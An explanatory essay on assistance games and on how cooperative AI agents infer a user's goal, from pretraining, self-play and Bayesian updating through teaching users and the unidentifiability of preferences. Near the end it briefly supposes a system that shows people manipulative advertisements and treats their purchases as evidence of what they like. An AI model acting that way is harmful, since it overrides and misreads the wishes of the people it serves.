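# Pretraining versus learning shared goals from scratch in AI agents that cooperate with people

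## What does an agent know before it meets its user?

An AI agent that cooperates with a person works in the same setting and towards the same goal as that person. It may be a robot arm, a partner in a video game or a chatbot that helps to write code. Usually only the person knows exactly what the goal is, and the agent has to infer it from what the person says and does. Researchers disagree about how much the agent should have learned before it meets its user. Most current assistants begin with pretraining, which is training on a large body of data, usually from people, before any training for the agent's task. Other agents begin with almost nothing and learn by practice, either in simulation or with the person they help.

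### A helper without the plan

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up a simple case of this in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person wants to build a particular house and sees its plan as a transparent blueprint over the game, but the assistant can't see the plan. They share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, including air. At each step a player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Both players gain a point for a change that brings the building closer to the plan and lose a point for a wrong one. They therefore share a goal, but only the person knows what the finished house should look like. Theorists call this an assistance game.

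Suppose the person lays a rectangle of blocks on the ground. A useful helper would start digging out the foundation inside it. To do this, it needs three kinds of prior knowledge.

One thing the agent knows beforehand is how the game world works. For example, a player cannot break air and can reach only a limited distance. The game offers more than 20,000 actions at every step, but most are impossible at any one time, so an assistant that didn't know the rules would waste most of its turns.

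Another kind of prior knowledge is how people act and communicate. Suppose the assistant has built the walls too high and the person breaks one block in the top row. The only physical change is one missing block. The assistant can read this as a correction and take down the rest of the row only if it assumes that people break blocks that are wrong and expect a partner to infer that the others in the row are wrong too.

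The last is knowledge of which goals people tend to have. The game allows more than $10^{400}$ different goals, far too many to consider one by one, but houses have enough in common that an assistant expecting one can guess the shape of a roof from its first few blocks. How much this matters depends on the job, since digging a foundation takes very little knowledge of the plan, while adding the final decorations takes a lot. Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant on one set of houses and test it on another, so it starts each test with a general idea of houses but doesn't know which one its user wants to build.

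An agent's assumptions before it has any evidence are its prior, which researchers write as probabilities over possible goals or behaviours. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied machines that a person and a computer steer together, such as a small drone coming in to land. Earlier methods, they noted, tended to assume that the model of the world, the set of possible goals and the rule for how the user acts given a goal were all known. They saw problems with all three assumptions. An accurate model of the world can be harder to learn than the task itself. A fixed list of goals leaves out the ones that people can recognise but not easily specify. People also make systematic mistakes, which mislead a program that infers intentions from actions.

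Knowing how a person behaves is easily confused with knowing their goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) has an example of the difference from Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players make and serve soup. In one kitchen, tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup, but a person who dislikes onions may still pick up only tomatoes. An agent could predict quite well how this person walks, waits and hands things over, and still drop an onion into the tomato soup because it assumes that everyone wants the highest score.

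The two are also linked because an agent can infer a goal from an action only by assuming something about how people choose actions. For example, a person might want one of two shapes, where the larger contains every block of the smaller plus an extra, and start with a block common to both. If people place blocks in any convenient order, this first move reveals little. If they choose moves that make their plans clear, a person who wanted the larger shape would have started with the extra block, so the move suggests the smaller shape. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which also uses a block-building task, treats it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the assistant's change of belief depends on the person's whole way of choosing actions as well as on the action it saw. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies a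 similar point to assistants that can ask questions. Such an assistant uses a model of its user to plan, and it will help actual users only if that model is reasonably realistic.

### How agents learn

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action, given what the agent has observed. In most recent work, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Before training, the weights are typically random, so the agent's behaviour is close to arbitrary.

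Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. The agent observes the situation and acts, the situation changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Actions that lead to reward become more likely. As *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, the agent must divide its time between exploring unfamiliar actions and exploiting those already known to lead to reward.

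An agent learning a cooperative task needs a partner, and the easiest one to supply is a copy of itself. This training, called self-play, needs no people, and the partner improves as the agent does. But the agent practises only with a partner that shares its habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) give the example of two players who meet face to face and have to get past each other. They succeed if both go left or both go right. This choice is a convention, and nothing in self-play favours the convention that people happen to use.

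Behaviour cloning uses recordings of people to train a network to predict what a person did next in each recorded situation. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the person's actual action more probable. Developers can use the trained network as the agent itself or as a human model, which stands in for a person while another agent trains. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used it as a human model in a simplified version of Overcooked. They recorded pairs of people playing together, cloned their behaviour, and trained a new agent alongside the clone by reinforcement learning, treating the clone as part of the environment.

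Pretraining works on a much larger scale. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest viewing such data as a record of people solving many kinds of tasks, in which a file of computer code, for example, shows how someone solved a programming problem. On this view, pretraining supplies all three kinds of prior knowledge at once, and it is hard to tell which part of the data supplied which kind. Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model. Developers may train the model to copy examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or use reinforcement learning, often to favour responses that people rate more highly (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF).

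Reinforcement learning can pull an agent a long way from human behaviour, so developers often add a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the agent's behaviour departs from a reference. The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler, after two statisticians. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, use one for simulated driving. They clone the behaviour of human drivers from a set of recordings, freeze the clone, and then train a new driver in self-play to minimise

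$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\tau(\cdot\mid o)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid o)\big)\right]$$

Here $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $\pi_\theta$ is the new driver's policy with weights $\theta$, and $\tau$ is the frozen clone. The last term penalizes differences between the probabilities that the two assign to each action, averaged over the observations $o$ that the new driver encounters. Suppose the clone steers right with probability 0.95 and otherwise steers left. The penalty is zero for a policy that does the same, about 0.49 for one that steers each way half the time, and about 2.65 for one that steers right only 5% of the time. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts, and setting it to zero leaves only self-play.

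When developers fine-tune a language model using reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the penalty usually discourages the model from moving far from its original version. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that this training is approximately Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model as the prior, in the mathematical sense, and the reward as the evidence.

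### What "from scratch" can mean

Researchers use "from scratch", or the Latin *tabula rasa* (blank slate), for several starting points. Often they mean only that the weights are random. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) uses the phrase this way for an agent that has to learn to see and navigate at the same time. An agent that starts with random weights can still learn from human data. Cornelisse and colleagues describe their driver as trained from scratch, and its weights are random at the start, but the penalty ties it to recordings of people throughout training.

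In the strict sense, learning from scratch means starting from random weights and training without human data. Strouse and colleagues exclude human data by training cooking agents entirely on simulated partners.

"From scratch" can also refer only to the user's goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes a helper that watches a player assemble coloured blocks and must generate plausible guesses about the player's aim "from scratch", meaning without being given a list of candidates. Such a helper may already know a great deal about blocks and about people. Sometimes the phrase means that the agent has had no training of any kind before deployment, so it starts learning in its first session with the user.

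Even an agent that is blank in all these ways has some structure. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) makes this point about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without records of human games. DeepMind described it as "starting *tabula rasa*", but its programmers had built in the rules, a representation of the board and a procedure for searching through possible moves. Marcus distinguishes between an agent's built-in algorithms, built-in representations, built-in knowledge and experience, and argues that a true blank slate would have almost nothing but experience. The objection also applies to cooperative agents. An agent that learns a cooking game without human data still trains in a kitchen that someone programmed, and its goal comes from a reward that someone chose.

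### Four kinds of agent

A self-play agent for the cooking game has thoroughly learned its kitchen and the score it should maximise, but it has only played with itself. An agent that trains against a human model has also learned some human habits, though this knowledge is only as good as the recordings used to build the model. A fine-tuned language model has broad knowledge of the world, of people and of what they commonly ask for, but not of what its current user wants.

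An assistant that trains only on its own user is the least familiar of the four. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) built an interface that turns a person's raw signals, such as hand gestures in front of a webcam, into actions in a game. The interface starts out random. As the user tries to do something with it, the program measures how closely the user's commands are related to the changes that follow on the screen, and adjusts itself to strengthen that link. The user gives no ratings and never says what the task is. The method assumes that people's commands are less noisy when an interface is more intuitive. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a related situation mathematically. A human and an assistant without a common language interact over many rounds, and both learn along the way. The assistant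 sees what the human does but not what the human prefers.

| Agent | Weights at the start | Data from people before it meets its user | Training before it meets its user | Knowledge of this user's goal at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | Random | None | With copies of itself | Complete, if the game's score is the goal |
| Agent trained against a human model | Random | Recordings of people at the task | With the human model | Complete in the soup game, none in the house-building game |
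| Fine-tuned language model | Pretrained | Vast amounts of text, plus examples and often ratings | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | Only what people in general tend to want |
| Assistant that trains only on its own user | Random | None | None | None |

Some real systems do not fit in a single row of the table. The driving agent with the KL penalty combines self-play with human data. The 2018 drone-landing method can start from random weights, or it can practise in simulation first and then adapt to its user. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), a pretrained language model writes a game-playing policy as code and improves it using feedback from self-play alone. Whether this counts as learning without human data depends on whether one considers only the policy or also the language model that wrote it, which was pretrained on human text.

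### The main positions

Carroll and colleagues hold that an agent needs data about how people really behave, because a partner who acts unexpectedly can ruin a joint plan. Strouse and colleagues answer that a varied enough set of simulated partners can replace human data, and *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) extends the idea to varied surroundings. Laidlaw and colleagues treat pretraining as a useful start but want assistants to remain uncertain about the user's goal while learning it through interaction. The most radical position is that developers should drop pretraining. The investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, attribute this position to the company of reinforcement-learning researcher David Silver, which plans to build a system that discovers all knowledge through its own experience.

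These positions conflict less directly than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of prior knowledge. The dispute over the cooking game is about human behaviour, in a setting where the score mostly determines the goal. Laidlaw and colleagues are concerned with goals. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, focus mainly on knowledge of the world, such as theorems and scientific findings that no human record yet contains. They would still let users state their goals and report whether they are satisfied. They also do not regard experience and human data as exact opposites, pointing out that a dog learns entirely from experience and that people are part of that experience.

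## How can an agent learn a shared goal from interaction?

An assistant that does not know its user's goal can treat the goal as a hidden fact and look for evidence of it in what the user does. The assistance game puts this idea into mathematical form. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it by the following parts:

- a set of states $S$, such as all possible arrangements of blocks and players
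- a set of actions $A^H$ for the human and another, $A^R$, for the assistant
- a transition rule $T$, which gives the probability of each next state after both have acted
- a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, where each parameter $\theta$ stands for one goal the human might have
- a reward function $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which pays both players the same amount
- a prior $P_0$ over starting states and goals, which both players know
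- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

Chance draws a state and a goal from the prior. The human sees both, but the assistant sees only the state. At every step the players act, observe each other's action and score the same reward. The aim is to find the pair of policies with the highest expected total:

$$\max_{\pi^H,\,\pi^R}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

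The assistant's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far but not on the rewards, so the assistant has to work out the goal from the human's behaviour.

Under this definition, the assistant already knows the rules of the world, the possible goals and how probable each one is. It only has to learn from interaction which goal this user has.

### From two players to one

The problem is easiest to follow when the human's policy is fixed. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues studied this case in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). A user picks a goal, such as opening a certain folder on a computer, and then chooses actions with fixed probabilities that depend on the goal and the current state. The assistant takes turns with the user and may do nothing on its turn. Because the user's policy is fixed, the assistant can treat the user as part of the environment. If it knew the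 goal, it could plan in the ordinary way. But the goal is a hidden part of the state, so the assistant faces a single-agent problem called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

The assistant keeps a belief $b(\theta)$, the probability it currently assigns to each goal, and updates it by Bayes' rule after each human action:

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta')\, b(\theta')}$$

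The assistant can choose its best action using only the current state and this belief about the goal. What happens next depends on the state, the goal and the players' future actions, so earlier events matter only for what they reveal about the goal.

A human who is free to choose a policy complicates this, because they can react to what the assistant believes. But the human has seen everything the assistant has seen, so they can work out its belief. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's depends only on the state and its belief, and the human's depends on those and the goal. Their proof uses an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both players see, tells the assistant what to do, and gives the human a rule that names an action for every possible goal. This turns the game into a POMDP with $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden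 states, which is much easier to solve than a general game in which both players have private information.

Planning can still be very hard. With five human actions and ten possible goals, the coordinator must choose at each step among $5^{10}$ rules for mapping goals to actions, which is nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. Its method also doesn't require the human to act perfectly rationally. Fern and colleagues showed that even with a fixed user, exact planning is PSPACE-complete, meaning as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But their proof relies on an unusual user whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to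 help.

A new assistant usually doesn't know how its user behaves. To make the assistant useful early on, Fern and colleagues gave it a prior that favours near-optimal user policies, and let it update this prior as it watched the user. The assistants saved users substantial effort in two simple computer games with human players and in a tool that offers shortcuts to folders.

### How much a prior is worth

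Suppose that a user has one of two goals, A or B, and that each action fits the true goal with probability 0.8 and the other goal with probability 0.2. The assistant starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. After one action that fits A, its belief in A is

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.80$$

and after a second it is 0.94. The pattern is clearer in odds, because each action that fits A multiplies the odds on A by four, from 1:1 to 4:1 to 16:1. The table follows three assistants with different priors whose user wants A and takes only actions that fit it.

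| Actions seen that fit A | Belief in A, even prior | Belief in A, prior favours A | Belief in A, prior favours B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.996 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.9998 | 0.94 |

A prior of 0.94 on the correct goal is thus equivalent to two observations. An equally strong prior on the wrong goal takes four observations to reverse, two to return to even odds and two more to reach 0.94. These counts assume that every action points to the true goal. In practice, one action in five points to the wrong goal and cancels one that points to the right goal, so an assistant with an even prior needs 3.3 actions on average to reach 0.94, and one with the wrong prior needs 6.7. If the prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, no amount of evidence can raise it.

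In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli found, for a restricted kind of problem, a limit on how many points an assistant loses by not knowing the user's goal. Before each step, the assistant prepares for one action that the user might take. If the action is good for the user's goal, the user accepts the help and both gain a point. If not, the user ignores the help and loses nothing. On average, an assistant that always prepares for the action it considers most probable scores at most the entropy of the prior over goals below an assistant that knows the goal.

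The entropy measures how uncertain the prior is, and the case where the goal fully determines the user's actions shows where it comes from. Whenever the assistant guesses wrong, it had given the user's actual action a probability of at most one half. Seeing that action therefore at least doubles the probability of the true goal. A goal that starts at probability $q$ can double at most $\log_2(1/q)$ times, so the assistant can make at most that many mistakes. The limit is one mistake for two equally likely goals and about 1,330 for $10^{400}$. Every piece of prior knowledge that halves the number of candidates lowers the limit by one.

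This would make prior knowledge of goals helpful but hardly essential. But the result assumes that the user does well without help, always accepts good help and never suffers from bad help. A partner who puts blocks in the wrong place breaks the last condition, because somebody has to remove them.

### When to act, wait or ask

When mistakes are penalized, the assistant has to decide whether it knows enough to act. Suppose it can help only once, and gains a point for helping with the right goal and loses one for helping with the wrong goal. If it gives probability $p$ to the more likely goal, helping immediately earns $2p - 1$ points on average, which is 0 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.6 when $p$ is 0.80, and 0.88 when $p$ is 0.94.

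Waiting gives the assistant another observation but delays the help. At a belief of 0.5, one observation raises the value of helping from 0 to 0.6, so waiting is worthwhile if a step of delay reduces that value by less than 0.6. At a belief of 0.80, one more observation has no value on its own. An action that fits the belief doesn't change the assistant's choice, and one that doesn't fit only returns the belief to 0.5, where both choices are equally good. Waiting can still be worthwhile because the assistant could then keep watching, but only if each step of delay reduces the value by less than about 0.15. At a belief of 0.94, this limit drops to about 0.05.

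The assistant could also ask the user. If the user always answers truthfully, helping after a question earns a full point before the penalty for asking, so asking beats helping at once when that penalty is less than $2(1-p)$. This threshold is 1 at a belief of 0.5, 0.4 at 0.80 and 0.12 at 0.94. Asking must also beat waiting. If each step of waiting has a penalty of 0.1, the best plan based only on watching is worth 0.59 starting from a belief of 0.5, so a question is worth asking only if its penalty is less than 0.41.

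When the assistant should help also depends on the penalty for a mistake. If helping with the wrong goal loses nine points, helping is better than doing nothing only when the assistant's belief in the goal is above 0.9, so it needs to see two fitting actions before it helps. All of these calculations depend on the assistant's prior. A confident prior leads it to act sooner and ask less, which saves the user's time if the prior is right. If the prior is wrong, the assistant will make mistakes that a less confident one would have avoided by waiting.

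### Learning from a user who teaches

The user in these examples gives evidence by accident. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the user knows that the assistant is watching and so has a reason to give better evidence. This is the main difference from the model of Fern and colleagues. In one example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The assistant then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1 - \theta$, and the assistant initially considers all values of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

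Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the human very slightly prefers staples. Working alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02 points. From that choice, the assistant would infer only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, act on the average value of 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, for 1.00 point, the assistant makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 points on their own items but gains 4.1 from the assistant's. In the best solution of this game, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, although someone working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

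They also simulated a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen goals. The robot estimated the goal more accurately from demonstrations designed to teach than from demonstrations designed only to earn the most reward. The demonstrator was a program in both cases, and the authors admit that no one can program a real user to follow the human's part of an optimal pair of policies.

Teaching matters most when the task is short. In the block-building example of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, the user's shape needs a block at the side next. The only other possible shape needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. An assistant that doesn't account for teaching expects a user who wants the other shape to start with the side half the time, so seeing a block at the side only doubles the odds on the right shape. If the assistant began with a probability of 0.7 for the wrong shape,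 the odds on the right one rise from 3:7 to 6:7, a probability of 0.46, and the assistant completes the wrong shape. It would do the same after seeing a block on top. Whenever the prior for the wrong shape is above two thirds, the user can't prevent this mistake. More observations would correct the assistant's belief, but the building is finished before they arrive.

An assistant that expects to be taught does better here, because it treats a block at the side as a deliberate signal for the right shape. Some researchers worry that the assistant then depends on an assumption about teaching that may be false. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* replies that such an assistant responds more strongly to the user's actions whether or not the assumption is true, which gives the user more control. The point about control is fair, but users would still have to discover which actions the assistant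 takes as signals.

### Training an assistant to learn from its partner

An assistant can learn to infer its partner's goal without explicitly applying Bayes' rule. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (Woodward, Finn and Hausman, 2019) trained a neural network to do this just by rewarding it and its partner when the task went well. In most of the experiments, two agents moved around a five-by-five grid containing ten objects of two kinds. Only one agent, the principal, knew which kind to collect. Both agents gained a point for each correct object and lost one for each wrong object, and each game lasted ten steps. The assistant's network had a memory, cleared before each game, that let it use what it had seen the principal do earlier in that game.

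After 150,000 training steps, the researchers tested the pairs on new arrangements of objects. A principal trained to work alone scored 4.0. A principal with an assistant scored 4.6, close to the 4.9 scored by pairs whose assistant could see the goal. The assistant helped more when the principal lost 0.4 points for each move. In that case, a principal alone scored 1.2 and the pair scored 3.6, with the assistant contributing 3.2. The principal had learned to give a brief hint, sometimes by staying still, and then leave the work to the assistant.

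Other behaviour emerged when the researchers changed what the agents could see or know. When each agent saw only the neighbouring squares, the assistant followed the principal until an action revealed the goal. In another version, the assistant knew the goal in half of the games, and the principal could not tell which half. The assistant learned to request information by moving into the principal's view. The principal responded by stepping towards the object if the assistant should collect it, and by staying where it was if not.

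For the test with people, the agents saw the game as an image and had to collect either lemons or plums. They trained for four million games, in 40,000 steps of 100 games each. Ten people then played 20 games with a trained assistant and 20 without. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 alone. During these games the assistant received no reward and no separate demonstration, so it had to learn which fruit to collect by watching the person play.

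The trained principal scored 4.6 with the same assistants. Woodward and colleagues traced people's lower score to the 12% of their games in which the assistant went for the wrong fruit throughout. Without those games, people scored 4.7, which was statistically no different from the trained principal. The assistants could work well with people once they had the right goal, but they sometimes misread human behaviour because they had previously watched only a program.

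These assistants learned from scratch by the strict definition, because their weights were random at the start and their training used no human data. But all they learned from their users was which of two fruits to collect, and they could learn this from a few moves because they had already played four million games. Woodward and colleagues say that people and assistants need a common prior understanding of what actions mean, and that the training with a principal is meant to provide it.

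### Starting without a common code

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (ICML 2026) studied how well a human and an AI assistant can do together if the human's actions have no agreed meaning at the start. Their game runs for $T$ rounds. In each round, the human has one of $N$ preferences and takes one of $M_H$ actions. The assistant sees the action and chooses one of $M_A$ responses. It then learns how much reward the pair earned, but not what the preference was or what a different response would have earned. For example, a person might be deciding how to use a panel of unlabelled buttons while a machine tries to learn what each button should do.

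They measure success by assistance regret:

$$R_T^{\alpha} = \alpha \max_{\pi_H,\, \pi_A} \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H, \pi_A; \theta^{(t)}\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(\pi_H^{(t)}, \pi_A^{(t)}; \theta^{(t)}\big)$$

The first sum is what the best fixed code would have earned on the same sequence of preferences, and the second is what the pair earned. The factor $\alpha$ lowers the standard of comparison. The main result uses $\alpha = 1 - 1/e$, so it compares the pair with about 63% of the best fixed code's total. Regret then grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$, apart from logarithmic factors. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but making it ten times smaller takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

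The human and the assistant use different algorithms. The human's algorithm uses all the preferences so far to plan a code for both players, then follows the human's half. It rarely changes the plan, to give the assistant time to adapt. The assistant runs a separate learning program for each action the human might take. Each program tries out responses, learns to favour those that earn reward, and adjusts when the human's plan changes.

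The standard of 63% comes from a limit on computation. Suppose the person has ten buttons but a hundred possible preferences, and each response satisfies some of those preferences. The pair then has to find the ten responses that together satisfy the most preferences. This is the maximum coverage problem, and Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than $1 - 1/e$ (about 63%) of the best coverage is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues extend the limit to their game, showing that no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can reach a higher standard with regret that shrinks at a useful rate, unless the problem classes RP and NP are the same, which most computer scientists doubt.

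A small amount of preparation makes learning much faster. In a second version, the players share a random string from the start, which works like a codebook. When the human's plan changes, the human can spell out the new code through a series of actions, and the assistant looks it up without trial and error. Regret then grows only as $T^{1/2}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Making the average shortfall ten times smaller now takes about 100 times as many rounds. Nobody yet knows whether a pair can reach this rate without agreeing on something first.

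These algorithms are "provably efficient", meaning that the computation stays manageable as the game grows and the average shortfall eventually disappears. The theorems do not guarantee that the assistant learns quickly. With ten actions for each player, and with the unstated constants in the formulas set to 1, the reward in the first guarantee stays below zero until about $10^{15}$ rounds have passed, or about eight billion with the codebook. Actual learning could be far faster, since these are worst-case bounds and Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that their dependence on the number of actions may be too pessimistic.

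A real user would also have to follow the human's algorithm, and the assistant would need to know the reward after every round. The sequence of preferences must also be fixed in advance. If an opponent could choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds, no learning method would work well. With three preferences and two signals, the pair would keep losing at least a sixth of a point per round. What ordinary users want next often depends on what the assistant has just done, even though they are not trying to defeat it.

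In *Achieving Alignment Through Adaptive Play* (Isa, Burden and Ratliff, 2026), the helper never tries to work out the goal. It has no access to the objective or the values it takes, yet repeated play provably leads both agents to optimal policies. An agent can therefore sometimes learn to help with a goal without learning what the goal is, at least if the interaction goes on long enough.

### When users are still learning what they want

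All of these games assume that the human knows the goal. But someone arranging a desk may have to try several layouts before knowing which one is comfortable. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a very simple version of this situation. There are several options, each with an unknown average reward. In each round, the person suggests an option, and the robot chooses either that option or a different one. The person then experiences the reward, but the robot sees only the suggestions.

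If the person already knew the best option and made only occasional slips, the robot could choose whatever the person suggested most often. This rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. A person who had bad luck with the best option on the first try may stop suggesting it. The robot treats this as a settled preference and keeps choosing something else, so the person never gets the experience that would correct the mistake. A better robot makes sure that the person keeps trying every option, but less and less often.

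Chan and colleagues tested this with four options, 50 rounds and simulated people who followed different learning rules. They trained some robots with the person's actual learning rule and others on the assumption that the person already knew the best option. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no help.

| How the simulated person learns | Robot knows the learning rule | Robot assumes the person already knows |
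|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Stays after a reward, switches after none | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well (upper credible limit) | +2.43 | +1.28 |

In three of the four cases, a robot with the wrong assumption about the person's behaviour made the result worse than if the person had no help. The person who stays or switches learns poorly alone but benefits the most from help, because the robot can infer from each suggestion whether the last option paid off. When the robot assumed the right behaviour, this pair did almost as well as the best unassisted learner. Informative choices can therefore help the pair more than good ones.

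In another version, the robot had to choose each round whether to act or let the person act. It learned to proceed in three stages. First it tried out the options itself so that the person could experience them, which would be unnecessary if the person already knew the goal. Then it let the person act to see which option they chose, and finally it took that option for the remaining rounds.

Lawrence Chan, who led this work as a student, judged in 2026 that almost nobody in AI safety had built on the paper, mainly because assistance games had never been widely adopted. By 2022, RLHF had become the standard way to use human preferences. It is much cruder than an assistance game, since no human acts alongside the AI and nothing represents people's uncertainty about their own wishes. But developers could apply it to large models, while assistance games were too hard to use in complicated settings.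 When the human is also learning, the robot even has to track beliefs about the human's beliefs. Chan also considers the theory to have been rather unfruitful, and says the bandit paper showed why modelling human learning matters but not how to do it for real people.

This seems right as an account of how developers build chatbots. Computation may be less of an obstacle now, since the house-building assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues copes with an enormous number of possible goals. But an agent still needs a realistic account of human behaviour, because actions alone do not reveal a goal.

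## Can behaviour reveal a goal without prior assumptions?

A hand of poker shows how little an action can reveal about a goal. Alice has strong cards. Bob has been betting confidently but probably has weaker ones. Alice can call, which means matching Bob's bet and comparing hands, or fold, which gives Bob the money. She calls. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that her call fits two opposite goals. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has misled her into thinking he has the better hand. She may also be calling out of habit.

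| What Alice wants | How she chooses | What she does | What a good adviser would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| To win the money | Judges correctly from the cards that her hand is better | Calls | Call |
| To let Bob win | Judges wrongly from Bob's manner that his hand is better | Calls | Fold |
| Nothing in particular | Always calls | Calls | Either |

All three explanations give the call a probability of 1, so seeing it leaves the odds between them unchanged. Watching Alice for longer would still not reveal her goal without an assumption about how she acts on it. If she saw Bob's cards and called with the better hand, most people would conclude that she wants the money. But they would be assuming that she acts sensibly when she knows the cards. She would also call if she wanted Bob to win and reliably did the opposite of what served her goals.

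### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann generalise this by dividing a person into two parts. The reward function $R$ gives the value of each action in each situation. The planner $p$ turns any reward function into a policy, and contains the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer can at best learn the policy $\pi$, which covers what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation of the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

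The theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ for which $p(R) = \pi$. The proof is to choose the planner that produces $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Further observation can't identify the reward function, because the observer already knows the whole policy.

An assistant can't avoid the problem by acting cautiously either. If every planner is possible, then for any policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could lose. Suppose the right choice in the poker game is worth 1 to Alice and the wrong choice −1. An adviser who always says "call" loses 2 points if Alice wants Bob to win. An adviser who tosses a coin loses 1 point on average whichever goal Alice has, and no adviser can guarantee a smaller loss.

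The ambiguity is more troubling when the assistant can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are equally consistent with the advertisements having overridden what people wanted.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. One way to measure the simplicity of an explanation is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure, three absurd explanations of a person do very well:

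- The person wants nothing, and the planner simply lists what they do in each situation.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do in each situation, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these three explanations needs only a program for the policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy's program, because running the planner on the reward function produces the policy. So these three are always among the simplest. Reversing the sign of the reward function and making the planner reverse it back also adds only a few symbols, so a person's true goal and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

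Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones, which would make this problem worse. They argue mainly that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. For instance, irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, change what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

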